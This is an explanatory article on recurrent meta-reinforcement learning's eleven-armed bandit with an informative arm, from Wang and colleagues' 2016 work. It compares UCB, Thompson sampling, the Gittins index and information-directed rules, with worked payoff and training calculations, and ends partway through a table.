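# Bandit experiments with an informative arm in recurrent meta-reinforcement learning

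## Bandits, recurrent networks and the two papers of 2016

A small neural network, trained at DeepMind in 2016 on a simple gambling task, gave up reward on its first choice of each game, learned from that choice where a larger reward was, and spent its remaining choices collecting it. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reported the result as one of seven small demonstrations of recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, a training method in which a network with a memory practises on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one without further training. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described nearly the same method in the same month, November 2016, and tried it on different tasks.

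### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit," old slang for a slot machine. A gambler chooses among several levers, or arms, that pay out differently, without knowing the odds. In the basic version given in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has K arms and T turns. On each turn it pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed probability distribution. It doesn't see what the other arms would have given. A news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks has a problem of this form, as does a doctor who must choose among untested treatments for one patient after another.

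The player can learn about an arm only by pulling it, so each turn is a choice between exploiting, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploring, which means pulling another arm in case it is better. A player who never explores can get stuck on a worse arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate this with three arms that pay 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and otherwise pay nothing. Suppose the player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm, happens to pull the worst one twice, and wins both times. That arm now looks best, because its estimate has risen while the other two are still 0.5. Further pulls tend to keep its estimate above 0.5, since it pays 70% of the time, so the player keeps choosing it.

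Researchers score bandit players by regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the average payoff of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average payoff of the arm pulled on turn t. Ten pulls of the 0.7 arm when the 0.9 arm is available give a regret of 2, whatever the machine paid on those turns. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same quantity as a sum over arms: the number of times the player pulled each arm, multiplied by how far that arm's average payoff falls short of the best arm's. Every pull of an inferior arm therefore adds its full shortfall to the total, and what the player learned from it counts only if it makes later pulls better.

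### Three rules that people designed

The rule called UCB, for upper confidence bound, works by optimism. In Slivkins's version the algorithm first pulls every arm once. After that it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n(a)}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the arm's average payoff so far and $n(a)$ the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. The second term is large for a neglected arm and shrinks with use, so a neglected arm gets the benefit of the doubt until its own record settles the matter.

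Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, keeps a probability distribution over the payoff of each arm, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence so far. Russo and colleagues give an example in which the player has tried two arms a thousand times each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and a third arm only a few times, with an estimated success rate of about 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18 and the second almost never. The second and third arms have similar estimates, but only the third has been tried so few times that it still has a realistic chance of being the best.

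The Gittins index is calculated for each arm from that arm's record alone, and the player pulls the arm with the highest index. Duan and colleagues describe this strategy as optimal when the game never ends and later rewards are discounted. Wang and colleagues call it optimal for games of fixed length, which Gittins's theorem does not support.

"Optimal" here means Bayes-optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward for a player who knows the distribution from which bandits are drawn, but not which bandit they are playing. It explores exactly when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate reward given up. Computing this policy is infeasible outside a few special cases, such as the Gittins setting. The 2016 method addresses this problem by training a network on bandits from the distribution. After playing enough of them, the network may come to approximate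 the Bayes-optimal policy.

### How a network learns to learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. When the program is a neural network, the algorithm does this by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs. A recurrent network also stores information in its activations, a memory that it carries from each step to the next. The activations change with every input, even when the weights stay fixed.

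Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning uses both. For a bandit it goes like this:

1. The training program draws a new bandit at random from a fixed family and clears the network's memory.
2. Before each pull the network receives two inputs, the arm it pulled last and the reward it got. Wang and colleagues also feed in the number of the current turn.
3. The network updates its memory from these inputs and puts out a probability for every arm. The program picks an arm by those probabilities, and the bandit pays.
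4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat to the end of the episode, which is the whole run of pulls on that one bandit.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward of an episode, and a new episode begins with a new bandit.
6. After many episodes the experimenters freeze the weights and let the network play bandits that it has not met. Only its memory can change now, and the program still clears it between episodes.

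In Wang and colleagues' first bandit experiment, each episode consisted of 100 pulls on a two-armed bandit, with a new success probability between 0 and 1 drawn for each arm. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, and testing used 300 more with the learning rate set to zero.

The best arm changes from one episode to the next, so the weights cannot store which arm is best, but they can store a procedure for finding it. That procedure takes in rewards and improves the choice of arm, so it is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it runs entirely in the activations. In the standard terminology, used in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the slow training that changes the weights is the outer loop and the fast adaptation within an episode is the inner loop.

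To check that the network relied on the reward input, Wang and colleagues removed it and kept the other inputs. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task. Hochreiter and colleagues had already trained a network's memory in this way in 2001, but for supervised learning, where the network receives the correct answer to the previous question. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward. These inputs don't show which action would have been better, so the network can benefit from exploring.

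What the outer loop maximises matters a good deal for the rest of the story. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, simplified for a bandit, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p(b)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $b$ for a bandit drawn from the family, $r_t$ for the reward on turn t and $\gamma$ for a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count less. The sum runs over the whole episode and starts with the first pull. Some other forms of meta-reinforcement learning grant a free period of exploration in which rewards do not count. This one does not. A first pull that pays badly lowers the score, so training favours it only if the later pulls of the same episode gain more than it lost, after discounting.

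*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if the outer loop reaches the best possible weights, the network's behaviour matches the Bayes-optimal policy for the family of tasks it trained on. Reinforcement learning often settles on worse weights, however, and the match holds only for that family. Beck and colleagues list poor performance on tasks outside the training family as the main drawback of the method. Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained networks on two-armed bandits with linked arms, where one arm's success probability was always 1 minus the other's. These networks did better than networks trained on independent arms whenever the test bandits had the link, but worse when the test arms were independent, because they kept inferring one arm's success probability from the other's.

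One well-known family of meta-reinforcement learning methods works through memory. In the other, which began with MAML, the outer loop finds good starting weights and the inner loop changes them by ordinary training steps on the new task. Hoppmann and Scholz's survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the 2016 method as the first landmark of the memory-based family and ends with much larger systems from DeepMind.

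### Two papers with one method

Duan and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, called their version RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind in London, used the term "deep meta-reinforcement learning". Later authors, including Beck and colleagues, use RL² for both. The two groups used different recurrent networks (an LSTM at DeepMind, a GRU at Berkeley) and different outer-loop algorithms, but the design is the same.

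The two papers in effect swap the meanings of "trial" and "episode" in their bandit experiments. Wang and colleagues call one pull a trial and the whole run on one bandit an episode. Duan and colleagues call the whole run a trial and divide it into episodes, each of which is a single pull because their bandits have no sequence of states. Both reset the network's memory only when a new bandit begins, which Wang and colleagues describe as resetting it at every new episode, and Duan and colleagues as keeping it across episodes and losing it between trials.

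The larger difference is in the tasks. Duan and colleagues drew the success probability of every arm independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that a trained network mostly kept up with the rules people had designed for such bandits. They also tested randomly generated decision problems with ten states and a maze that the network saw as images. Wang and colleagues ran an independent-arm test too. Their network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB and higher regret than the Gittins index, although the published curve averages the five best of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so a typical run may well have done worse. Comparing the two papers, they described the tasks of Duan and colleagues as relatively unstructured and said their own main interest was structured tasks, where the whole family shares a regularity that a network can learn to use. They called the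 two perspectives complementary.

The informative arm belongs to the structured side, and of the two papers only the one by Wang and colleagues includes it. Their third bandit experiment had eleven arms, one of which gave a small reward whose size identified the arm with the highest reward. The bandits of Duan and colleagues have no such arm, though later writers often cite the two papers together. When arms are independent, a pull gives information only about the arm pulled, so the only reason to try an arm is that it might be the best one. The informative arm is never the best one, so a player seeking the highest reward on the next turn has no reason to pull it. It is useful only because it helps the player choose on later turns.

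The maze task of Duan and colleagues comes a little closer. The network had to find a target, received a small penalty for every step, and then got a second attempt at the same maze. In small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second, so the network was carrying information forward. But it gathered that information by looking for the target, which also earned the reward, so it never had to give up reward to learn more.

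That choice also interests people who worry about AI risk, because information is useful for almost any goal, harmless or not. They ask whether training on ordinary rewards can make a system willing to give up reward for information, and whether the system would stay willing in situations its designers did not plan for. The results from the 2016 network are relevant to the first question, in a setting small enough to work out by hand. They provide little evidence on the second, because the information led to reward within the same short episode and the test bandits came from the family on which the network had trained. Wang and colleagues themselves were interested in how quickly a network can adapt to a new task and in what their results might mean for neuroscience.

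## The payoffs of the eleven arms, and why standard algorithms miss the informative one

In each episode, one of the arms a1 to a10 is the target and pays 5 on every pull, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, a11, pays a tenth of the target's index, from 0.1 when a1 is the target to 1.0 when a10 is. Payoffs have no randomness within an episode, and a11 pays a different amount for each target, so a single pull of a11 identifies the target.

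An episode lasts five pulls. Before each episode, the program picks the target at random from the ten candidates, while a11 always keeps the same position and code. The player therefore only has to find out which arm is the target. Everything else stays constant across episodes, so a network can store it in its weights during training.

Pulling a candidate arm reveals much less. Pulling a4, for example, shows only whether a4 is the target. If it isn't, nine candidates remain, and the player has no reason to prefer any of them.

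### What each strategy earns

Wang and colleagues report that the average payoff of a first pull is 0.55 for a11 and 1.4 for any of the ten candidates. The other numbers in this part are calculated from the payoffs rather than taken from their experiment.

The payouts of a11 run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with a mean of 0.55. A candidate pays 5 with probability 1/10 and 1 with probability 9/10, so its mean is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A player who starts with a11 instead of a candidate therefore gives up 0.85 in expected reward on the first pull.

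A player who starts with a11 knows the target from the second pull onwards and collects

$$0.55 + 4\times 5 = 20.55$$

on average. The alternative is to search the ten candidates blindly, moving to a new one after each miss and staying with the target after a hit. The chance of having found the target by pull t is t/10, so the average reward on that pull is 1 + 4t/10, and the five pulls together bring

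$$1.4+1.8+2.2+2.6+3.0 = 11.0$$

For a player who doesn't use a11, the best strategy is to try a new candidate after every miss until the target turns up, because an untried candidate pays at least 1, the same as a known miss, and might pay 5. This blind search fails to find the target within the five pulls in half of all episodes. Its average total is 11.0 per episode, the most a player can expect without a11.

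A player might also try one candidate first and turn to a11 only after a miss. The guess succeeds one time in ten, and the episode then brings 25. Otherwise the episode brings 1 from the miss, 0.55 on average from a11, and 15 from three pulls of the target. The average is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 16.55, or about 17.4, which is less than the average from pulling a11 first.

These totals count every pull equally, but Wang and colleagues trained the network with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives the five pulls weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.4096. Discounting works against a11, because the loss comes at once and the gain comes later, but it doesn't change the order of the strategies.

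| Strategy | Average total over five pulls | With a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a11, then the target four times | 20.55 | 12.36 |
| Try one candidate, then a11 after a miss | 17.40 | 10.00 |
| Try up to two candidates, then a11 after two misses | 14.64 | 8.37 |
| Search the candidates blindly | 11.00 | 6.81 |
| For comparison: know the target in advance | 25.00 | 16.81 |

Regret is how far a strategy falls short of the bottom row, which represents a player who already knows the target. Starting with a11 has an expected regret of 4.45, all of it from the first pull, while blind search has an expected regret of 14. The 4.45 is larger than the first-pull cost of 0.85 because that cost compares a11 with the best choice open to a player who doesn't know the target.

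### How cheap the information is

If an episode had only one pull, choosing a11 would be a mistake, since it pays 0.55 on average against 1.4 for a blind pull, and the player would have no chance to use the information. With two pulls, a11 is the better start, because pulling it and then the best arm earns 0.55 + 5 = 5.55 on average, against 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 for blind search. Over the full five pulls, starting with a11 loses 0.85 on the first pull compared with blind search but gains 10.4 over the other four.

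Starting with a11 would still beat blind search if these numbers changed considerably. If a11 charged the player a fee instead of paying a small reward, starting with it would bring 20 minus the fee, so the fee would have to reach 9 before blind search did equally well. If the outer loop discounted later rewards more steeply, the discount factor would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.22 before blind search caught up.

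The player therefore gives up very little reward to get the information. Pulling a11 first is the right choice even for a player who plans only one pull ahead, or who discounts future reward far more heavily than the training did. The amount given up is also the same in every episode, and the information is always complete. A network that learns to start with a11 has learned to give up some reward for information, which is what Wang and colleagues set out to demonstrate. The task can't show how much reward the network would give up, or how long it would wait to benefit.

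### What Thompson sampling, UCB and the Gittins index do here

Thompson sampling misses a11 even when it starts with correct beliefs about how the program sets up an episode. Wang and colleagues gave it these beliefs by supplying the true prior. On each turn, the algorithm draws one possibility from its current beliefs, such as "the target is a7", and pulls the arm that would be best if that possibility were true. That arm is always one of the ten candidates, so the algorithm never pulls a11. After a miss it drops that candidate, and after a hit it keeps pulling the same arm, which matches the behaviour Wang and colleagues describe. This blind search has an expected total of 11.0.

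The algorithm's beliefs included the code of a11, and it would have read the code correctly after a pull, but it has no step that values an arm for the information a pull would provide. In most bandit problems it does well without one, because the promising arms are also the ones worth knowing more about. Russo and colleagues describe the method as suited to problems in which testing the most promising actions is the best way to learn which one is optimal. On this task it does no better than a greedy player, who always takes the arm with the highest expected payoff on the next pull. The greedy player also searches the candidates one by one and also averages 11.0.

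UCB fails earlier because the standard version pulls every arm once before it applies its formula, and here it has eleven arms and only five pulls. It is still trying new arms when the episode ends, and it moves on even after it has hit the target, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason it did worse than Thompson sampling. If it goes through the arms in order, it pulls a1 to a5 and averages 5 × 1.4 = 7.0. If it takes them in random order, a11 is sometimes among the five and the average drops to about 6.6. Pulling a11 doesn't help it find the target, because it keeps a separate record for each arm and can't use one arm's payout to learn about another.

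A better-informed UCB avoids the wasted opening round but still never pulls a11. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes the general form of the rule, which pulls the arm with the highest average payoff that is still plausible given everything the player knows. That value is 5 for an untried candidate and never more than 1 for a11, so such a player would search blindly and average 11.0, like Thompson sampling.

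The Gittins index also misses a11, because it scores each arm using only that arm's own record. An arm's score always lies between its average payout and the highest payout it might give. a11 therefore scores at most 1.0 and an untried candidate at least 1.4, so the index never selects a11. Gittins's theorem doesn't guarantee that the index is optimal here, because it covers only independent arms, and Russo and colleagues note that it fails for more complicated problems.

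In games of fixed length without discounting, the Gittins index strategy is only a heuristic, even when the arms are independent. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) supports it as a good heuristic for two arms with Gaussian noise, so Wang and colleagues' comparison with it on two-armed bandits is still demanding, though it is not a comparison with the true optimum.

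### The revealing action

Wang and colleagues cite Russo and Van Roy for earlier problems similar to their informative-arm bandit. The closest is an example that Russo and Van Roy call "a revealing action". One of K ordinary actions, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. An extra action, number 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. Its reward is 1/2 when action 1 is the winner, 1/4 when action 2 is, and so on. Action 0 never gives the highest reward, but one pull of it identifies the winner.

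Thompson sampling and UCB never choose action 0. They test the ordinary actions one at a time, so their expected regret grows in proportion to K. With 100 ordinary actions, this search takes an average of 49.5 losing pulls to find the winner. A player who starts with action 0 has a total expected regret of just under 1, whether K is 10 or 1,000.

The two tasks differ in a way that matters for Wang and colleagues' claim, because the revealing action in the 2014 example usually requires no sacrifice of immediate reward. With ten ordinary actions, a blind first pull earns 0.1 on average, while action 0 earns about 0.146. Action 0 has the higher average whenever there are four or more ordinary actions. A greedy player, who considers only the next reward, would then pull it first, learn the winner and play perfectly from then on, while Thompson sampling would have to search. (This is calculated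 from the published payoffs; the 2014 paper does not discuss it.) The example shows that Thompson sampling can overlook information that requires no sacrifice, but it does not test whether a player will give up immediate reward for information.

The 2016 payoffs do test for foresight. The wrong arms pay 1 instead of 0, so a blind first pull earns more than the informative arm, a11. A greedy player would therefore not start with a11, and a player who does must in some way be taking later rewards into account.

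The revealing action provides what Russo and Van Roy call indirect information, which is useful feedback about actions other than the one the player takes. Another of their examples shows that the weakness isn't confined to arms with a secret code. One of d components is valuable, and the player may bet on a single component or spread the bet over several. A spread bet is more likely to include the valuable component but pays less when it does, so the expected reward is the same. Betting on half of the remaining components each time rules out half of them and finds the valuable one in log₂ d steps, or 10 steps for 1,024 components. Thompson sampling and UCB bet on one component at a time, because only single-component bets can be optimal, and in the worst case they need about d steps.

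The other example is a shop that recommends several products at once to a customer of unknown type. The best selection contains only products for that customer's type, so Thompson sampling and UCB always offer products of a single type and learn about one type per visit. A mixed selection would test several types at once.

Lattimore and Szepesvári proved a stronger result in *The End of Optimism?* (2016), which appeared a month before the paper by Wang and colleagues. They study linear bandits, in which each arm has a known list of features and its average payoff is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. Payoffs are noisy, so a single pull can't determine an arm's average payoff.

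Lattimore and Szepesvári's counter-example has three arms. Arm A pays 1 on average, arm C pays less by a small ε, and arm B pays 0. A and C have nearly the same features, so telling them apart by pulling them takes a number of pulls that grows like 1/ε². Pulling B directly measures the one weight that decides between A and C. An optimistic algorithm soon has enough evidence that B is inferior and stops pulling it, so it must then separate A from C by pulling them. The best strategy keeps pulling B for the information. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the optimistic algorithm's long-run regret to the best achievable regret grows without bound. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a similar, less formal argument for Thompson sampling.

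The result concerns the limit of very long games. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that both kinds of algorithm are close to optimal by the usual worst-case measure, and they call their own alternative "extraordinarily naive". Still, the result confirms that the standard algorithms' failure on the 2016 task reflects a general weakness, since any rule that drops an arm as soon as it is clearly inferior will sometimes drop a valuable source of information.

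### Rules that put a price on information

Russo and Van Roy proposed a remedy, information-directed sampling, two years before Wang and colleagues trained their network. On each turn the algorithm chooses the probabilities π with which it will pull the arms so as to minimise the ratio

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

The numerator is the square of Δ, the expected regret of the next pull. The denominator g is the information the pull is expected to give, measured by how much it reduces the player's uncertainty about which arm is best. A pull scores well if its expected regret is low or it is expected to give a lot of information. Only information about which arm is best counts, so the algorithm doesn't collect facts that would not change its choices.

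Before the first pull of the eleven-armed task, the ten possible targets are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

- A pull of a11 has an expected regret of 5 − 0.55 = 4.45 and removes all 3.32 bits. The ratio is 19.80 / 3.32, or about 6.0.
- A pull of a candidate has an expected regret of 5 − 1.4 = 3.6. One time in ten it removes all 3.32 bits. The other nine times it removes only 0.15, by reducing ten possibilities to nine. The average is 0.47 bits and the ratio is 12.96 / 0.47, or about 27.6.

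Every shift of probability from the candidates to a11 lowers the ratio, so information-directed sampling always pulls a11 first. That pull reveals the target, so the algorithm can then pull the target without regret and therefore scores the optimal 20.55.

Information-directed sampling has no component specific to revealing arms, and in Russo and Van Roy's simulations it also did better than UCB and Thompson sampling on ordinary bandits with independent arms. Its defect, which the eleven-armed task hides, is that the ratio doesn't account for the number of pulls left. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long games and kept it the same on every turn. In an episode of a single pull, it would still choose a11 and lose 0.85 on average, because it would have no later pull in which to use the information.

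An older rule, the knowledge gradient, does count the remaining pulls. It estimates how much a pull would improve the best available choice, multiplies that improvement by the number of pulls left afterward, and adds the pull's own expected reward. Before the first pull, the best available choice is a candidate, worth 1.4. After a pull of a11, it is the target, worth 5, an improvement of 3.6. After a pull of a candidate, it is worth 1.8 on average, an improvement of 0.4. With four pulls left afterward, a11 scores 0.55 + 4 × 3.6 = 14.95, and a candidate scores 1.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.0. With one left, a11 still scores higher, 4.15 to 1.8. With none left, a candidate scores higher, 1.4 to 0.55. The knowledge gradient thus gives the right first pull for episodes of any length up to five pulls.

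The knowledge gradient succeeds here because a single pull of a11 gives the whole answer. Russo and Van Roy show that it can fail badly when the player has to combine several observations before any of them changes the best choice. In their example, one action is known to give a reward of 1 half of the time. The other gives a reward of 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the player assigns the better case a probability of 1/4 or less. One success is not enough to make the uncertain action look better than the known one, so the rule assigns no value to trying it and never does, however long the game lasts.

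At least two rules in the literature of the time therefore solve the eleven-armed task in theory. Both need someone to specify the possible targets and the code of a11 beforehand, as the true prior did for Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues compared their network with Thompson sampling and UCB, and the results would have been much closer if they had used either of the two rules above instead.

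### The fair standard

The Bayes-optimal policy is the natural benchmark, but computing it is infeasible in most problems. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) explain in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* that the calculation has to cover every belief the player might come to hold, and that even in a small problem the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the game. The calculation is feasible in the eleven-armed task because the player can hold very few different beliefs. Either the player has identified the target and should pull it, or the player has ruled out some candidates and the rest are equally likely.

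The calculation works backwards from the last pull. Russo and Van Roy name this as the standard way to find the optimum. At each stage it compares pulling a11 with trying a new candidate, assuming the player makes the best choices afterwards. The table gives the expected reward from that point to the end of the episode for a player who has missed on every pull so far. It uses 0.55 as the average payout of a11 throughout. The true average varies slightly with which candidates the player has ruled out, but never enough to change which move is better.

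| Pulls left | Candidates left | Pull a11 next | Try a new candidate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.55 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.55 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.55 | 7.61 |
| 4 | 9 | 15.55 | 12.49 |
| 5 | 10 | 20.55 | 17.40 |

In the second row, two pulls and seven candidates remain. A new candidate is the target with probability 1/7, which brings 10 over the two pulls. With probability 6/7 it gives 1, and the player then makes a last guess worth 1.67 on average. The expected total is 3.71, well below the 5.55 from pulling a11. In every row but the first, a11 is the better move by a wide margin. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to pull a11, read the code, and pull the target four times. This averages 20.55, the most possible without knowing the target in advance. The calculation confirms the claim by Wang and colleagues that this is the optimal long-run strategy.

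UCB is designed for independent arms. Thompson sampling can use the links between arms once it has pulled them, but it cannot choose a pull in order to exploit those links. A trained network can beat both without an unusual ability to plan or explore, because the policy is simple enough to state in one sentence and any player who pulls a11 in the first few turns also beats them. A player who tries up to two candidates before a11 averages 14.64, more than Thompson sampling with the true prior, even though that player's first pull is wrong in every episode.

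Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that standard algorithms are not designed to exploit links between arms, and that designing an algorithm for a particular structure usually takes a good deal of analysis. Their method was meant to replace that analysis with training. The network learned from rewards alone that a11 held a code and that the code pointed to the target, whereas the two rules that assign a value to information work only after someone has supplied both facts. For a claim about learning, this counts in the network's favour.

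That argument supports the method, but it doesn't make Thompson sampling or UCB the right comparison. If training is to stand in for analysis, the trained network should come close to the optimal average, which analysis puts at exactly 20.55 here. A network that averaged 17.4 would beat Thompson sampling by more than six points and still have learned to guess before pulling the informative arm. To find out whether training taught it to give up immediate reward for information, one has to look at which arm it pulls first and how far its average falls short of 20.55.

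## How the network was trained and what it did

After training, the network followed the Bayes-optimal policy, pulling a11 first and then the target four times. Wang and colleagues describe the result in a few sentences and do not show the course of training. The network's design, training rule and settings still make it possible to work out how it could have learned to pull a11 first.

### The network

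The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network, with 48 units. Its inputs are the last arm, the last reward and the number of the current pull, as in the other bandit experiments. One output is a softmax layer, which turns eleven numbers into the probabilities of the eleven arms. The other is the value estimate, a single number that predicts the discounted reward still to come in the episode. The training rule uses the value estimate, but it plays no part in choosing an arm.

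An LSTM stores one number per unit, and together these numbers make up its cell state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in a later paper on the prefrontal cortex, write out the equations that the 2016 paper only cites. The cell state changes at each step by

$$c_t = f_t\circ c_{t-1} + i_t\circ\tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $h_{t-1}$ is the output of the units at the previous step, and $\circ$ multiplies unit by unit. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same inputs. A unit keeps its old content when $f_t$ is near 1 and takes in new content when $i_t$ is near 1. A third gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the outputs.

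The eleven-armed task needs little of this memory. After the first pull, the last arm and its payout are enough to choose the next one. If a11 gives 0.4, the best next pull is a4, and if an arm gives 5, the best next pull is the same arm.

Both outputs take their input from the same 48 units. The training set-up follows *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, in which Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained much larger networks to find goals in three-dimensional mazes. The bandit network has about 14,400 weights if the reward input has one slot for each possible payout.

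### The reward input

By default, Wang and colleagues fed the last reward into their networks as a single number. For the eleven-armed task they used a one-hot format "to facilitate learning". The input had a slot for each of the eleven possible payouts (0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and 5), with 1 in the slot for the payout just received and 0 in the others.

This format makes the code of a11 much easier to read. Suppose that a single softmax layer had to choose the right arm from the payout with a probability of 99%. If it received the payout as a number, it would have to choose a3 for 0.3 and a4 for 0.4, although these inputs differ by only 0.1. The weights of neighbouring arms would have to differ by more than 100, and the ten weights would span more than 900. With one slot per payout, a weight of about 7 from each slot to its arm is enough. The actual network has LSTM units between input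 and output, which changes these figures, but with a plain number it would still have had to separate inputs that lie close together.

The only ambiguous payout is 1, which the network gets for a miss and also from a11 when a10 is the target. To tell the two cases apart, it has to combine the reward with the last arm it pulled.

The format also doesn't show that 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the network has to learn the code as ten separate associations, and learning one doesn't help with the next. The network has no natural way to represent the rule "multiply by ten", and the format has no slot for a payout of 0.45. Wang and colleagues presented their method as a replacement for analysing each problem by hand, but they still had to list the possible payouts before training, which is a small part of that analysis.

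### The training rule

Wang and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) describe in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actor part of the network chooses arms, and the critic part estimates value. Mnih and colleagues run many copies of a game in parallel so that successive updates do not all come from similar situations. Wang and colleagues ran a single copy. Parallel copies matter less for bandits because every episode is a new random draw.

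After an episode, the algorithm works out a return for each pull, which is the discounted reward from that pull to the end, and compares it with the value estimate that the network gave before the pull:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{5-t} r_5, \qquad \delta_t = R_t - V_t$$

The difference $\delta_t$ is an estimate of the advantage of the chosen arm, meaning how much better it did than the network's average behaviour in that situation. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

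$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left[\,\delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t) + \beta_v\,\delta_t\,\nabla V_t + \beta_e\,\nabla H_t\,\right]$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the arm it pulled.

- The policy term raises the probability of an arm that did better than expected and lowers the probability of one that did worse.
- The value term moves the value estimate towards the return that the network actually received.
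- The entropy term moves the eleven probabilities closer together. $H_t$ is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when all arms are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues found that this term improves exploration, because it keeps the network from settling too early on always making the same poor choice.

The settings for this experiment were as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
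| Copies of the game in parallel | 1 |
| Pulls per update | 5 (a whole episode) |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.8 |
| Value coefficient β_v | 0.05 |
| Entropy coefficient β_e | falls from 1.0 to 0.0 during training |

The second row matters most for the informative arm. In longer games the algorithm usually updates the weights before the game is over, using the value estimate in place of the later rewards. Here one update covers the whole episode, so the return of the first pull contains all five real rewards. If the network pulls a11 and then the target, the reward of 5 from the second pull counts towards the first pull in the same update. Mnih and colleagues contrast this with one-step methods, in which a reward directly changes only the value of the action just before it and affects earlier actions indirectly, over many updates.

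Wang and colleagues do not say whether they clipped rewards during training. Mirowski and colleagues clipped rewards at 1 for some of their networks to keep training stable, and those networks did not distinguish apples worth 1 point from goals worth 10. The same clipping would have made the target worth the same as a miss in the bandit experiment. The bandit network learned to prefer the target, so its training signal must have differed between the two.

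### How the first pull gets credit for later rewards

The figures in this part come from the payoffs and the discount factor of 0.8, not from a record of the actual training.

The network starts every episode with a cleared memory and the same input, so its probabilities for the eleven arms on the first pull are the same in every episode. Training has to raise the probability of a11.

At first, training makes the network less likely to start an episode with a11. An untrained network pulls all arms about equally often, whatever it has seen, so its first pull has no effect on the later ones. Episodes that start with a11 have an average return of 3.67, and those that start with a candidate have an average return of 4.52. Once the value estimate has settled near the overall average of 4.45, a11 has an advantage of about −0.77, so the policy term lowers its probability.

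The network learns what a11's payouts mean from the rewards on later pulls. Suppose that by chance it pulls a11, gets 0.4, and then pulls a4, which pays 5. The second pull has an advantage of about 3.7, while any other candidate would have had an advantage of about −0.3, so the update strengthens the path from the slot for 0.4 to a4. Random play produces enough of these episodes. Out of 1,000 random episodes, about 91 start with a11, and in about 29 of those the network also hits the target on a later pull, or about three for each of the ten payouts.

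The return after a11 rises as the network learns more payouts. For a11 to be the better first pull, this return has to exceed the return from starting with a candidate arm, which also rises as the network learns to stay on the target once it finds it and to move on after a miss.

| What the network has learned | Average return, a11 first | Average return, candidate first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 3.67 | 4.52 |
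| To search the candidates, but none of a11's payouts | 5.01 | 6.81 |
| To search, and two of the ten payouts | 6.48 | 6.81 |
| To search, and three of the ten payouts | 7.22 | 6.81 |
| All ten payouts, and to use a11 after a miss | 12.36 | 10.00 |

(In the third and fourth rows, the network searches blindly after a candidate or after a payout that it has not learned.)

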